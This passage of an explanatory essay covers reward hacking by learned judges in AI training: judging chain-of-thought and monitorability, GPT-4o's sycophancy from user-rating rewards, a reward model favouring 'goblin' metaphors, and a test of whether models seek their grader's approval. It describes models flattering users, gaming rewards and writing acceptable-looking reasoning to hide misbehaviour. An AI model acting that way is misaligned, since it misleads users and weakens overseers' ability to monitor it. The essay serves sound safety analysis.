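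Written rules, however, are less definite than an answer key. A judge may be given the rule that the policy must refuse to help with serious crimes and still misjudge whether a question about locks is a request for such help. Like a rubric, the rules can also be incomplete. *On deliberative alignment*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects to using the model to judge its own outputs and raises the concern that the method will teach models only to avoid technical breaches of the rules. The first objection is strongest when the policy and the judge are derived from the same model, because they may misread a rule in the same way.

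Developers also have to decide whether the judge should see the policy's reasoning. OpenAI tries to keep reasoning out of the reward because it is useful for spotting misbehaviour, and a policy rewarded for acceptable reasoning may learn to write it regardless of what it does. In 2026, the company disclosed that it had accidentally graded reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Its investigation found no clear loss in how well the reasoning could be monitored, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* broadly agreed, judging that the evidence removed 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have added about deployment. DeepSeek took the opposite approach and had its safety model score R1's reasoning.

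### GPT-4o: a reward from users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users could tell whether a reply pleased them, but usually not whether its advice would turn out well. Because the judgements came from people, the episode is evidence about learned rewards in general, but only weak evidence about using stronger AI models as judges.

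The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

Changes that are harmless separately can cause trouble together. Suppose, for example, that the reward is a weighted average of two signals. The main signal gives a candid reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while a signal based on user ratings gives them 5 and 9.

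| Weight on user ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7.55 | 6.45 |
| 25% | 7.25 | 6.75 |
| 35% | 6.95 | 7.05 |

The candid reply still scores higher after either of two changes that would each raise the weight from 15% to 25%. If both are made and their effects add up, the weight reaches 35%, the flattering reply scores higher, and training starts to favor it. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights or how it turned ratings into a reward.

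The tests before release didn't detect the problem. Automatic evaluations looked good, but none of the ones that could affect the launch measured sycophancy. A trial with a small share of users also went well. This isn't surprising, because such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in the reward. As in Liu and colleagues' experiment, the check shared a weakness with the training signal. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

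OpenAI changed the model's instructions within days and then restored the previous version of the model. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a shorter OpenAI account from the same week, reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

### Goblins: a reward for a playful style

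From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

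The company then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The Nerdy reward scored the ones that did higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't describe the judge or give its size, but *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the AI-risk research institute MIRI, calls it a reward model.

This audit is more informative than most incident reports because it examines the reward directly. But the outputs it compared differed in more than one word. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the judge was meant to reward playfulness. Adding or removing only the creature would have shown whether the judge gave higher scores for goblins in particular. Training would have made goblins more common in either case.

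The habit spread beyond the Nerdy setting. During training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in outputs written without the Nerdy prompt as in those written with it. Yue and Vance similarly found that a preference for long answers carried over to new questions. OpenAI also reused model outputs as examples for later models to imitate, and found many goblins and gremlins among the examples for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. A flaw in one judge can therefore affect later models, even after the judge is no longer used, if outputs it scored highly become training data.

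OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, to suppress the habit.

### Several changes and no control run

These accounts show that learned rewards can fail in released products, but not how often, because companies choose what to publish. The failures with the most public detail are also ones that users could notice, such as flattery and goblins. Users would be much less likely to notice fluent mistakes like those in Wang's mathematics experiments.

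Routine documentation fills few of these gaps. The training section of OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.4 Thinking* describes reinforcement learning in general terms. OpenAI disclosed the accidental grading of model reasoning separately and explained the goblins in a blog post after the release.

The causes are also uncertain. To find out which change made GPT-4o sycophantic, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with different combinations of changes. There are 11 ways to combine two or more of the four changes, and a full-scale run for each would be expensive. Similarly, R1's final scores don't show what would have happened if DeepSeek had used 200 or 800 steps of preference reward instead of 400.

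Developers can run smaller controlled tests on a finished model. In July 2026, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research described a test of whether a model is trying to please its grader. They train the model to believe that the grader rewards a certain style of code. If the model adopts the style, it may be seeking reward, but it may also have assumed that the user wants that style, or the training may have made the style more familiar. The researchers therefore also lead the model to believe that the user, or OpenAI's leadership, prefers a different style, and observe whose preference it follows.
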